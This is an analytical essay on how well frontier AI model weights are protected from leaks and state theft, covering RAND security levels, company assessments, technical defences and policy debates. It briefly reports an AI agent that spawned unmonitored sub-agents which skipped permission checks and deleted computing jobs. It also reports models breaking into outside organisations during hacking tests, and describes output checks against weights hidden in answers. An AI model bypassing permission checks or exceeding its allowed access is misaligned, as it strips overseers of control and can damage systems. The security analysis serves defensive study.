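Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report on securing weights, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that no head of a leading AI company could name 50 employees and be 98% confident in each not to steal the weights. Even if one could, and gave all 50 permission to copy the file, the chance that none would leak it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so a leak would still be more likely than not.

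If Nevo's example had applied to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the chance that all three would have avoided a leak is only about 5%. Perhaps far fewer than 50 people at each company can copy the weights, or their employees are more trustworthy than Nevo assumed. But Nevo was also thinking of employees who had been bribed or extorted, and they would give the weights to whoever was paying or threatening them rather than post them on 4chan. The absence of public leaks is therefore good evidence that disgruntled or mischievous employees rarely publish closed weights, but not that bribed or extorted employees rarely steal them.

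### Do gated models usually leak?

Three of the four known cases were gated releases. That count can't be used to work out how often gated models leak, because it omits the gated models that did not leak, and there seem to be at least two of those.

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the largest version because it feared misuse. It shared that version with a few research partners from May and published the weights in November. No leak came to light in the six months between. The small number of recipients probably protected the model, since its 1.5 billion parameters took up only 3 GB at 16 bits and would have been easy to copy.

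OPT-175B was Meta's counterpart to GPT-3. In May 2022 Meta published several smaller versions and offered the full 175-billion-parameter model to researchers who applied for it. The evidence that it did not leak is indirect. When LLaMA leaked ten months later, Vice called it the first leak of a major technology firm's proprietary model. In August 2024, after more than a year of work on the subject, Nevo knew of two leaks, LLaMA and Miqu. That list omitted Stable Diffusion and NovelAI, but a public leak of a model the size of GPT-3 would have been hard to overlook.

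| Gated model | Recipients | Could hobbyists run it at home? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version (2019) | A few research partners | Yes | No known leak in six months, then published |
| OPT-175B (2022) | Approved researchers | No | No known leak by August 2024 |
| Stable Diffusion (2022) | About 1,000 researchers | Yes | Reportedly leaked after about a week |
| LLaMA (2023) | Approved researchers, perhaps thousands | Yes, the smaller versions | Leaked after about a week |
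| Miqu (by January 2024) | A few companies | Yes, after quantisation | Leaked within about four months of its main training |

OPT-175B helps show whether the leaked models got out because outsiders had the files or because hobbyists wanted them. Meta gave both OPT-175B and LLaMA to researchers who applied, but apparently only LLaMA leaked. OPT-175B took up 350 GB at 16 bits, and almost nobody could have run it at home in 2022, whereas the smallest LLaMA model soon ran on laptops. This suggests that giving outsiders the file wasn't enough to cause a leak, and that someone also had to want it badly. But these are only two models, and LLaMA was also better for its size, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from hardware.

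Three of the five gated models leaked, which is 60%, but that figure is nearly useless as an estimate. Even if the five were a random sample, the 95% range for the true share would run from about 15% to 95%. They are also far from random. Mistral's arrangement with its early customers became widely known because one customer's employee leaked the model. Without that leak, Miqu would be missing from the table rather than listed as a success. If developers had made 25 other private arrangements of this kind and none had leaked, the share that leaked would be 3 in 30, or 10%.

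The evidence is strongest for popular models that people can run at home and that a developer sends to a thousand or more recipients. Both known examples leaked within about a week, and a developer planning a similar release should expect the same. Among models that had few recipients or that few people could run, one leaked and two apparently did not. Three cases are too few to estimate a leak rate, but they show that a gated release can go months without leaking.

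### How many thefts would stay secret?

Hobbyists have good reason to publish weights, since they lose nothing by sharing them and benefit from what others do with them, as LLaMA's users did.

Unlike a leaker, a spy who steals model weights has reason to keep them secret. Publishing them would give the model to every rival of the spy's government and prompt the developer to look for the security hole and close it. The developer may also prefer to stay silent, as OpenAI did after its 2023 breach.

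This matters a great deal for the calculation about closed models. If only a share *d* of thefts ever becomes public, the upper limit on all thefts is

3 ÷ (*d* × *n*)

| Share of thefts that becomes public | Upper limit per developer per year | Upper limit for three developers per year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Half | 0.43 | 1.3 |
| One in ten | 2.1 | 6.4 |
| One in a hundred | 21 | 64 |

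If one theft in ten becomes public, the limit on the theft rate rises tenfold. The clean record then rules out almost nothing, because it is compatible with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each losing weights twice a year. The record doesn't make that rate likely, since it is equally compatible with no thefts at all.

Nobody knows what share of weight thefts go undetected, but other intrusions suggest that skilled attackers can stay hidden for a long time. The SolarWinds attack, which investigators attribute to a group working for Russia's foreign intelligence service, began in 2019. The attackers put a backdoor in updates for a popular program that companies use to manage their networks. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the attackers then broke further into more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and several US government departments. Their software lay dormant for about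 two weeks, imitated the program's normal traffic and added itself to the list of files that antivirus tools ignore. By Nevo's account, the attackers had about 14 months of undetected access. Even after the attack was discovered, it was hard to establish what they had copied.

AI companies have missed intruders and insiders too, as Google did for about 19 months with Linwei Ding. More recently, Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models to find secret information on another machine in what was supposed to be a fictional scenario. Fortune (2026) reported that two organisations had not noticed until Anthropic contacted them, and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Anthropic did not name the organisations, which may have been much less well defended than an AI developer.

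All of these intrusions were eventually discovered, so we can't tell from them how many others remain hidden. But weight files are large, which should make stealing them easier to notice than most thefts.

Slow discovery weakens the record even if every theft is eventually discovered. If a theft typically takes 14 months to surface, the last 14 months of each developer's record can't yet count as free of theft. Leaving those months out reduces the total from 14 developer-years to about 10.5 and raises the limit from 21% to 29%.

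The lack of known thefts is stronger evidence about less capable attackers than about states. Nevo said that experts see tens of thousands of attacks a year by amateurs and opportunistic professionals, and that capable companies can usually detect and stop them. If these attackers were regularly stealing leading models, someone would probably have noticed. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that there was "huge uncertainty" about the most capable attackers, chiefly states. The public record therefore doesn't support a useful estimate of how often states steal weights, which could be never or several times a year.

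An operation to steal weights would need only a handful of targets, and narrow operations are especially easy to miss. While the Russian group was inside the networks of SolarWinds' customers, China was using a different flaw in SolarWinds' software to get into several US government agencies. Nevo thought few people discussed the Chinese operation because it had far fewer targets.

The number of known thefts could also rise suddenly. Nevo recalled that once investigators knew what the Russian group's software looked like, they "started finding it everywhere". If a state had used one method against several AI developers, discovering the first theft might quickly expose the rest.

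## Could a determined state steal a leading model today?

A determined state could probably steal a leading model today, although nobody outside the companies and the intelligence services can be sure. OpenAI and Anthropic can apparently stop most criminals. Experts doubt that either could keep out a state that made stealing a model a priority, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it could. No theft of a leading model is known, so this judgement is based on comparing the companies' defences with what states have done elsewhere.

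### What does RAND's scale measure?

Most assessments use a scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its authors listed 38 routes by which someone could steal weights. The routes fall into nine categories, as Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*, a law firm's summary, sets out:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the main security system altogether
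- attacks specific to AI
- nontrivial access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access to systems
- supply-chain attacks
- human intelligence, which means spying through people, for example by bribing an employee

A developer has to guard every route because an attacker needs only one that works. If a state had an independent 5% chance of success on each of the 38 routes, its chance of succeeding on at least one would be 1 − 0.95³⁸, or about 86%. The real chance could be lower, because a theft usually takes several steps that must all succeed, or higher, because a state can try the same route many times.

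RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by their skill, staff, time and money, and matched a security level (SL) to each class.

| Level | Attacker it should probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
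| SL4 | Leading state agencies on a standard operation | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The top state agencies on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The attacker's budget grows a thousandfold between SL3 and SL5. States also have advantages that a criminal group can't easily buy, such as legal protection for their hackers and the power to intercept communications.

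The claim made for SL5 is weaker than those for the other levels. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. Suppose that means an 85% chance of stopping any one such operation. If four developers all reached SL5 and a state attacked each of them, the chance that all four would keep their weights would be 0.85⁴, or about 52%.

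### How much of the scale is judgement?

The researchers collected real examples of successful attacks, consulted outside experts, and estimated how feasible each route would be for each class of attacker. They also proposed protections against each class, which they called preliminary. Two reviewers, one at RAND and one at another think tank, commented on the draft.

This is a sensible way to work when there is no better evidence, but an example can prove that a route has worked against somebody without showing how often it would work against a particular developer's network. Researchers have no repeated test attacks by an intelligence service on an SL3 company from which to estimate that rate, and the people who know most about what states can do are the least free to talk about it.

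RAND defines each security level by the attacker it should stop, so a company that changes nothing can drop a level when attackers improve. The 2024 estimates predate models as good at hacking as Claude Mythos. Ten criminals with such a model may be able to do what once took a much larger team. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems first, so it is hard to say which side has gained more.

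A company rated below SL4 can't promise to stop a standard operation by a capable state, but such an operation could still fail.

### Where did the December assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. An Israeli account of the same report, ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), gives the same range. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, was more definite, saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Summaries that put the companies simply "below SL3" are therefore closer to her view than to the reviews' reported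 findings.

Anthropic objected to how the newspaper had characterised the reviews and said RAND had conducted them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That statement is the best public clue to who the reviewers were. Faisal mentions no reply from OpenAI. Neither company immediately answered questions from Reuters, which could not verify the Financial Times report.

Anthropic's objection is fair, because a team without internal access can't check whether a control works and could miss a good defence as easily as a bad one. The difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 therefore deserves little weight.

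Earlier estimates were similar or worse. The consultancy Gladstone AI spoke to insiders at leading laboratories and told The Washington Times (2024) that some assessments of security issues there were "totally untethered to reality". *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an older talk by a former member of Anthropic's security team, put most AI laboratories at SL2 or SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. These estimates are not fully independent, because few people have worked on the problem and they read each other's work. Together they suggest that security has improved somewhat since 2024 but has not reached SL4.

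### What does Anthropic say about its own defences?

The best evidence that neither company could reliably stop a state is Anthropic's concession in its August *Risk Report* (2026). According to a security blog's summary of the appendix on weights, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several zero-days (flaws still unknown to the software's maker). Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets the standard of protecting against those attackers.

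This is strong evidence about Anthropic, which knows its own network, but weaker evidence about OpenAI and Google, whose defences Anthropic can't inspect. The exclusion of sophisticated insiders may also explain the phrase "just below SL3", since SL3 is supposed to cover insiders as well as criminal syndicates.

The appendix lists ten controls. Grouped by purpose, they are:

| Purpose | Controls |
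|---|---|
| Make stolen passwords less useful | Physical security keys, approval of each device, hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts, rejection of sensitive commands from unapproved locations |
| Stop one person from acting alone | Approval by two people before anyone gets access to weights |
| Stop unapproved programs | A list of the only software allowed to run |
| Keep the file in place | Limits on outgoing traffic, separation of networks, restrictions on where cloud storage can be |
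| Notice an intruder | Central monitoring that looks for unusual activity |

Most of these controls would greatly hinder the kinds of intruder AI firms have faced so far, who often used stolen keys. None of the ten is aimed mainly at physical break-ins or at equipment tampered with before delivery, two of RAND's nine categories. Anthropic may have such defences and not have listed them. It also attached caveats to six of the ten controls but removed them from the public version without indicating which six. Removing the caveats makes sense if they would help an attacker, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge how well the controls work.

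One incident in the August report suggests how monitoring can fail. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and Anthropic's monitoring covered none of them. The company found out only because one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. It thinks the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this. The incident did not involve stolen weights, but a spy who took over such an agent and only copied files might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks, though its monitoring still doesn't cover all use of sensitive machines.

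Anthropic expects the problem to get harder for three reasons. It is adding computing power from several providers, whose security varies, and each addition gives an attacker another place to try. It expects models' abilities to improve faster than defences. Finally, as developers check their customers more carefully and make distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive compared with the alternatives.

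### What have the companies promised?

None of the three leading American developers has publicly committed to keeping out a determined state today. Their promises mostly depend on what future models can do.

Anthropic publishes roadmaps with concrete plans for security and other areas. It calls their contents "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and says it will publicly grade its own progress. A company that misses such a goal suffers some embarrassment but does not have to stop training or selling models.

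Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. The recommendations were for the whole industry, because one company's security achieves much less if its rivals' equally capable models are easy to steal.

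OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 uses the company's own standards and requires matching security controls for any model that reaches its "High" level of dangerous capability. If a model reached the "Critical" level, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate controls. That is the firmest wording of the three, but OpenAI decides when a model has reached that level and which controls are adequate.

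The White House accord of September 2026 could add some outside pressure. Its signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Internal controls could include protecting weights, but until the standards appear, we won't know whether they mention weights or set a required level of security for them.

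Anthropic has begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. That is closer to the access that RAND reportedly lacked. But Anthropic asks its evaluators for expertise in assessing what models can do. Someone with that expertise may not know whether a data centre could withstand a foreign intelligence service, so an audit of weight security would need different people.

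### Can the size of the file protect it?

A large file takes time to move, and a developer can make it take longer by limiting how much data leaves the machines that hold it. The basic calculation is

days needed = size of the file ÷ amount that leaves unnoticed each day

At 1 GB a day, a 1 TB file takes 1,000 days, or more than two and a half years. By then the model would probably be out of date. The result depends heavily on the daily amount:

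| Leaving unnoticed each day | 500 GB file | 1 TB file | 2 TB file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 500 days | 1,000 days | 2,000 days |
| 10 GB | 50 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| 100 GB | 5 days | 10 days | 20 days |

A 2026 study found that compression can greatly shorten these times. A developer that relies on file size for protection should therefore set its limit well below what the uncompressed size would suggest.

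Limits on outgoing traffic are the simplest defence. They apply to all traffic, so the developer doesn't need to recognise an attack. They work best for a model that the company is still training or using only for research, since little data needs to leave those machines. The limit has to cover the whole group of machines, because small allowances for thousands of servers can add up to a whole model.

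A model on public sale is harder to protect by limiting outgoing data, because its answers have to reach customers. The more they use it, the less the size of its weights protects it. Text is compact, at about 4 bytes per token, so a service that produces 10 billion tokens a day sends out only about 40 GB. But a service that produces 250 billion tokens a day sends out 1,000 GB, the size of a trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter. Any daily limit that let those answers through would also let through the same volume of weights.

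Anthropic includes traffic limits among its ten controls but has not published how low they are. No one has published a test of such a limit against skilled attackers inside a leading developer's network. The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes the limit covers every way out. A traffic limit wouldn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building or protect a copy that a partner keeps under looser rules.

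### Can a developer check that each answer came from the model?

Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, studied how to stop an attacker from stealing a model's weights by hiding pieces of them in the model's answers. They assumed that the attacker had taken over a server and that the service's answers added up to more data than the model itself. Filters that look for strange text give little protection, because the attacker can make the answers look normal.

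Their defence relies on how a model picks tokens, the words or parts of words that make up its output. Each choice is partly random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, the server should pick the same tokens again. A second server, which the developer protects separately, can therefore repeat the calculation and compare the results. An attacker who wants to hide information in the output has to change some of the tokens, and the comparison can reveal the changes.

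Two honest runs of a model don't always match. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the calculations, and a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. The checker has to accept these small differences, which leaves a little room for hidden information. Rinberg and colleagues measured how much and, on a model with 30 billion parameters, cut the amount that could escape to less than 0.5% of the traffic.

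Their example is a 1 TB model whose service sends out 1,000 GB a day. Without the check, the whole model could leave in about a day. With it, at most

1,000 GB × 0.005 = 5 GB a day

could carry hidden information, so the theft would take at least 200 days. This is a large improvement, and it changes what the attacker would get. If open-weight models stay less than a year behind, a thief who needed 200 days would receive the model when an equally good one might be only months from being free to download. Compression would weaken this defence too, because the thief would have less to move.

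The check also takes fairly little computation. A model can process a finished answer all at once, typically 3 to 10 times as fast as it can write one. Checking every answer would add roughly a tenth to a third to the work of writing them, and the developer could save money by checking only some.

False alarms could be a bigger obstacle. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as under 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. If the rate applied to whole answers, a service handling 100 million requests a day would raise up to a million false alarms a day at the first rate and 10,000 at the second. Staff could not investigate a million alarms a day, so the system would have to look for patterns across many answers.

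The experiments used four open-weight models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters. The leading closed models are probably much larger and run on many kinds of hardware, which could produce more innocent differences between runs. The method also fails if the attacker controls the checking server, and it doesn't cover a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour. Rinberg and colleagues present it as a step from SL3 towards SL4 and a basis for SL5, which seems about right because it blocks only one way of getting the weights out.

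### Can hardware keep the weights on approved machines?

Another defence is to encrypt the weights, so that someone who copies the 1 TB file from a disk can't use it without the key. The developer keeps the key on a separate system. Before a machine receives it, the machine's chip has to prove what hardware and software the machine is running, using a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. This is called attestation. If the machine passes, it decrypts the weights inside a protected area of the chip, which even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read.

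This is especially useful for a developer that runs models in other companies' data centres, because the developer no longer has to trust everyone who works there. RAND recommended making such protected areas standard, according to SecurityWeek's 2024 summary.

In a 2024 test on Nvidia's H100 chips, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that the protection slowed most typical requests to language models by less than 7%, and requests to large models hardly at all. So a developer can't easily argue that the protection would make its service too slow.

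How well confidential computing would withstand a state is much less certain. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University described TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server extract the secrets used for attestation with equipment costing less than $1,000. A state agency with access to a data centre could probably do the same. Chip makers can improve their designs, but data centres using current chips still need guards and searches.

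Hardware protection also leaves the approved software as a target, and a flaw in that software may let an attacker misuse a machine that passes every check. The system that hands out the keys needs protecting too, but it is easier to guard because it is much smaller than a network of thousands of servers. Protected chips are worth combining with traffic limits and output checks because an attacker who defeats the chip still has to get a very large file out unnoticed.

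### What would SL4 or SL5 cost?

The main drawback of better protection is probably slower research. Rosen told the Financial Times that it would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and giving employees less access to sensitive information (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Researchers would wait for permission more often and get new software later. AI agents that need broad access would also become harder to use.

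A simple calculation shows why a company might refuse. If a developer leads its closest rival by *L* months and security slows its progress by a share *s*, while the rival continues at full speed, the lead disappears after

*L* ÷ *s* months

A developer with a four-month lead would lose it in 40 months if SL4 slowed its work by 10%, and in 16 months if SL4 slowed it by 25%. These percentages are invented, because nobody has published a measurement of how much SL4 would slow a leading developer. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of SL4, since much of the lead was never secure if the rival or its government could otherwise steal each new model.

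Selling a model also makes it harder to secure. Weights are safest when a few copies are kept in one isolated place, but a popular service needs many copies in many data centres that customers can reach. SecurityWeek reported RAND's view that current methods probably can't secure future models that have to interact with the internet. A developer that insisted on SL5 for everything might have to give up much of its business with cloud partners.

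A developer could instead apply the strictest rules to its unreleased models. Fewer people use these, they can run in fewer places, and they are usually its most capable. Before selling a model, the developer would have to either accept more risk or wait until its partners' defences had improved. This approach would not help much if the developer released each model within weeks of finishing it.

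Better security also takes time. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimated that SL5 could require a massive investment and five years of research and development. On that estimate, even if developers had started when RAND published its report in 2024, they would not finish until 2029. SL4 should be quicker, but it still requires a company to change how its staff work every day, which is harder than buying equipment.

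If model weights become better protected, a state could try to steal the know-how instead. In July 2026, RAND extended its framework to cover this know-how and counted 44 ways to steal it. It noted that the simpler protections match good industry practice, which most leading developers may already follow. But defences that rely on the large size of weight files would not slow the theft of know-how.

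### Should governments help?

Without help or pressure, a company has too little reason to pay for SL5. It would bear all of the expense and delay, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories could do much more and that the government should require it. Requiring it of every leading developer would also remove part of the competitive disadvantage, since domestic rivals would slow down too, although foreign rivals would not.

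Rosen argued that developers would benefit from government expertise and classified assessments of the threats they face. An intelligence service may know which suppliers a rival state has compromised or which employees it has approached, and a company can't easily discover this on its own.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting some of that expertise from American intelligence agencies. The head of Strider, a firm that tracks state espionage, said that states now target big technology companies the way they target countries. Former officials know how such operations work, but they can't bring their old agencies' current intelligence or legal powers.

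Government involvement has risks of its own. The SolarWinds attack reached several US government departments, so government bodies are not necessarily secure. Officials who inspect a developer's defences also become targets for bribery and hacking, and a shared list of the developer's weaknesses would be valuable to a spy. Governments should probably help by giving developers threat intelligence, checking their staff and testing their defences, without asking for another copy of the weights.

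## Does the prospect of state theft make access restrictions pointless?

The prospect of state theft makes access restrictions much less useful against the state that steals, but not against criminals, terrorists or most other governments. The argument that theft defeats restrictions altogether goes like this:

1. A determined state can take the weights of any leading model.
2. What one state takes will spread to others, or that state will do as much harm with it as if it had spread.
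3. Restrictions on access therefore burden only honest users.

Few people defend the whole argument, but parts of it are common. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen assumed in a post that American AI laboratories were "fully penetrated" and that China was downloading their research and code every night. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had warned OpenAI's board about espionage, quotes the post in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, and concludes that the laboratories need far stricter security. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor count leaked weights among the shocks that a policy of restriction handles badly.

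### Could a state take every model it wants?

A leading intelligence service could probably steal a leading model, and some of its advantages are beyond an AI company's control. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that China requires researchers and organisations with any presence there to report newly found software flaws to the government, which passes them to its hackers. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) argues that protecting weights from foreign adversaries would take a level of security never seen before.

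But the argument requires a state to get every important model soon after it exists. A theft takes time and can fail. Banerjee suggests that a thief might get only one chance, because the developer would tighten its security afterwards, though he wouldn't be surprised if it got many. If a state stole one new model a year and each stayed the best in the world for four months, the state would have a leading model only a third of the time.

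Security that can't stop the best attackers can still reduce the number of successful thefts. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a 2025 essay, makes this point in reply to people who treat anything short of state-proof security as useless. A developer that could stop everyone except two or three state agencies would have excluded nearly all possible thieves. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China was not yet trying as hard as it could, so American security only had to stay ahead of the effort China was making.

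### What would a state do with stolen weights?

A state could use a stolen model for hacking, surveillance, weapons research or its own AI programme. How much it gained would depend on how far the model was ahead of its rivals. Aschenbrenner thought stealing GPT-4 without the recipe for making it would do little for China, but Nevo said a stolen model might advance the thief by years. Nevo's estimate seems too high for a model that anyone will be able to match within months, but it could be right for one well ahead of its rivals.

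Banerjee and Aschenbrenner both think the most dangerous theft would be of an unreleased model that is good at AI research. In Banerjee's example, the model makes such research five times as fast. Suppose the thief was 15 months of ordinary research behind. With the stolen model and as much computing power as the developer, the thief could do that work in three months. The developer would also be working five times as fast, so the thief wouldn't overtake it, but the developer's lead would shrink from 15 months to three. Aschenbrenner fears this because he thinks a lead of one or two years leaves time to make very powerful AI safe, but a lead of one or two months does not.

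None of these uses requires the state to share the file. Publishing it would help rivals and expose the theft. Banerjee expects that selling access to the public would lose money, because the original developer has more hardware and lower costs.

Selling the weights to a friendly government is more plausible. Banerjee thinks some governments might pay more than $100 million, but doubts the weights would be worth that much if free models were only a couple of months behind. A state could also help an ally or a criminal group by letting them use the model on the state's own servers. The model would then still be closed, but the state would decide who could use it.

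The other half of the claim is that a state that steals a model could do as much harm alone as if the model had spread. That is plausible for espionage, repression and war, where powerful states are already the main danger, but much less plausible for terrorism. A major state has its own biologists and hackers, so a stolen model adds less to its capabilities, and other states can threaten to retaliate. A small group might gain far more from a dangerous model and have much less to lose.

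### Two analogies: Soviet spies and American hacking tools

Soviet atomic espionage is the usual historical comparison. The United States designed its first atomic bombs at Los Alamos, a secret town that did not appear on maps, but Soviet intelligence still got in. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. They tested a close copy in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. It still had to find uranium and build the reactors and chemical plants that made plutonium.

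The Soviet Union was also reluctant to share. It promised China a sample bomb in 1957 but broke the promise two years later, and China tested its own bomb in 1964.

The Fuchs analogy understates what a thief gets from model weights. Fuchs handed over a design, whereas weights are closer to the finished bomb. A thief needs computing power to run them but can copy them at almost no cost, which was impossible with plutonium. The analogy fits stolen training methods better, since a state would still need chips, electricity and engineers to use them.

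Hacking tools resemble weights more closely, because they are also files that work for whoever holds them. The US National Security Agency reportedly used a tool called EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows, for more than five years. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it. A month later someone used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked the files on more than 200,000 computers, demanded a ransom, and disrupted hospitals across England.

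The case shows that a state can lose a secret it wanted to keep. The US and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry, so the attack is not a simple example of a tool reaching ordinary criminals. But criminals did use EternalBlue later, for example to mine cryptocurrency on hijacked computers. Microsoft had released a fix two months before WannaCry, so many of the victims had time to install it but hadn't.

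Hackers who obtain a state's secrets do not always publish them. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that hackers it linked to China had been using NSA tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published theirs. The tools stayed in use until at least September 2018, after the group seemed to have stopped operating, and Symantec thought the hackers might have passed them to an associated group. The hackers did not publish the tools, which later became public by another route. Stolen weights could also stay within a few groups or become public, although a terabyte file is harder to leak by accident than a small program.

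### Resilience, deterrence or lockdown?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation mainly for reasons other than theft. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, that states and rich organisations can easily afford the training, and that costs keep falling. Malicious actors can ignore licensing rules, and governments can't watch every data centre once a small one is enough to train a capable model. Enforcement would therefore have to become harsher every year. In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which depend on enriched uranium that is hard to get.

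They also object that nonproliferation depends on a single barrier. If a government relies on a few companies keeping their files secret, one leak can leave it with no defence. They would rather protect the likely targets. Controls on dangerous biological materials, for instance, work whether an attacker learned the method from a stolen model, a freely available one or a textbook.

This is a strong argument for building other defences but a weak one for giving up restrictions in the meantime, because defences take time to build and governments can do both. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. In a later essay, they accept that restricting advanced models might help in the short run and that early government testing could give defenders time to prepare. They also concede that nonproliferation might be necessary if AI became superintelligent, meaning vastly better than humans at nearly every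 mental task, but they consider this too unlikely to base policy on.

Recent evidence on cybersecurity makes the short run look more important than some assumed in 2025, when they wrote that automated flaw-finding tends to favour defenders. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3, a free Chinese model, took security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users and turned them into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Attackers can start work as soon as a fix is published, while defenders still have to get it onto millions of computers. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* made the similar point that ransomware gangs can change their tactics in a week, which is too fast for hospitals to match.

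*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that their policies may be right, but argues that the reason is AI's exceptional danger. A country that slows its own defensive work while its adversaries improve their attacks will fall behind. So someone can oppose broad restrictions without believing that AI is an ordinary technology.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call security that could keep out a superpower "implausible" for American AI companies, and want developers to concentrate on stopping terrorists and disloyal insiders. In a commentary on the paper, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks writes that SL5 would be daunting to achieve and is arguably much less important than SL3 or SL4. Many researchers at American laboratories have family in rival countries, and many would fail to get a security clearance. The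 December assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, so even the more modest goal of stopping terrorists and insiders is not clearly within reach yet.

Hendrycks and his co-authors would restrain rival states by deterrence instead. If one state seemed close to building a superintelligence that threatened the others, they could sabotage the project, covertly at first and by physical attack as a last resort. No state would try if it expected this response. Terrorists are harder to deter, so the strategy relies on keeping weights and advanced chips away from them. This is why Hendrycks and his co-authors think publishing a dangerous model could be worse than losing it to a rival state.

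The deterrence half of this strategy has drawn the most criticism. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that sabotage could escalate into war. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike on a data centre, which could lead to nuclear war. One reader of Hendrycks's commentary also doubted that a cyberattack could disable much for more than a few weeks. These objections don't apply to the nonproliferation half, since keeping weights from terrorists makes sense whether or not great powers can deter each other.

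Aschenbrenner also fears state theft but reaches almost the opposite conclusion. He wants data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, staff with security clearances, and constant testing by the NSA. He would apply these measures to the machines that serve models as well as those that train them. He accepts that they would slow research, but thinks a national lead growing at 90% of its former speed is better than one that spies erase at once.

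That comparison depends on how much spies would take. Suppose a rival's own research moves at 80% of the leader's speed. Without extra security, the leader pulls ahead each year by 20% of a year's progress, minus whatever the rival steals. Perfect security that slows the leader by 10% cuts that gain to 10%, but nothing is stolen. The security leaves the leader further ahead only if spies would otherwise take more than half of the 20% gain. That may well be true of an unguarded laboratory, but the tradeoff is much closer than a choice between 90% and nothing.

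Aschenbrenner also predicted that American companies would be years ahead if they kept their methods secret, and would otherwise leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. Two years later, free Chinese models are months behind. Stolen know-how could explain this, but so could independent research or distillation, and public evidence can't separate these explanations. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that US security agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation in September.

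### How much time does a restriction buy?

If the aim is delay, two events can end it: the weights leak to the public, or someone publishes an equally good model. Suppose an open-weight model catches up after *L* years, and leaks happen at random at an average rate of *r* a year. The chance that no leak has happened by time *t* is e^(−*rt*). Adding this up over every moment from the start until *L* gives

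expected exclusive period = (1 − e^(−*rL*)) ÷ *r*

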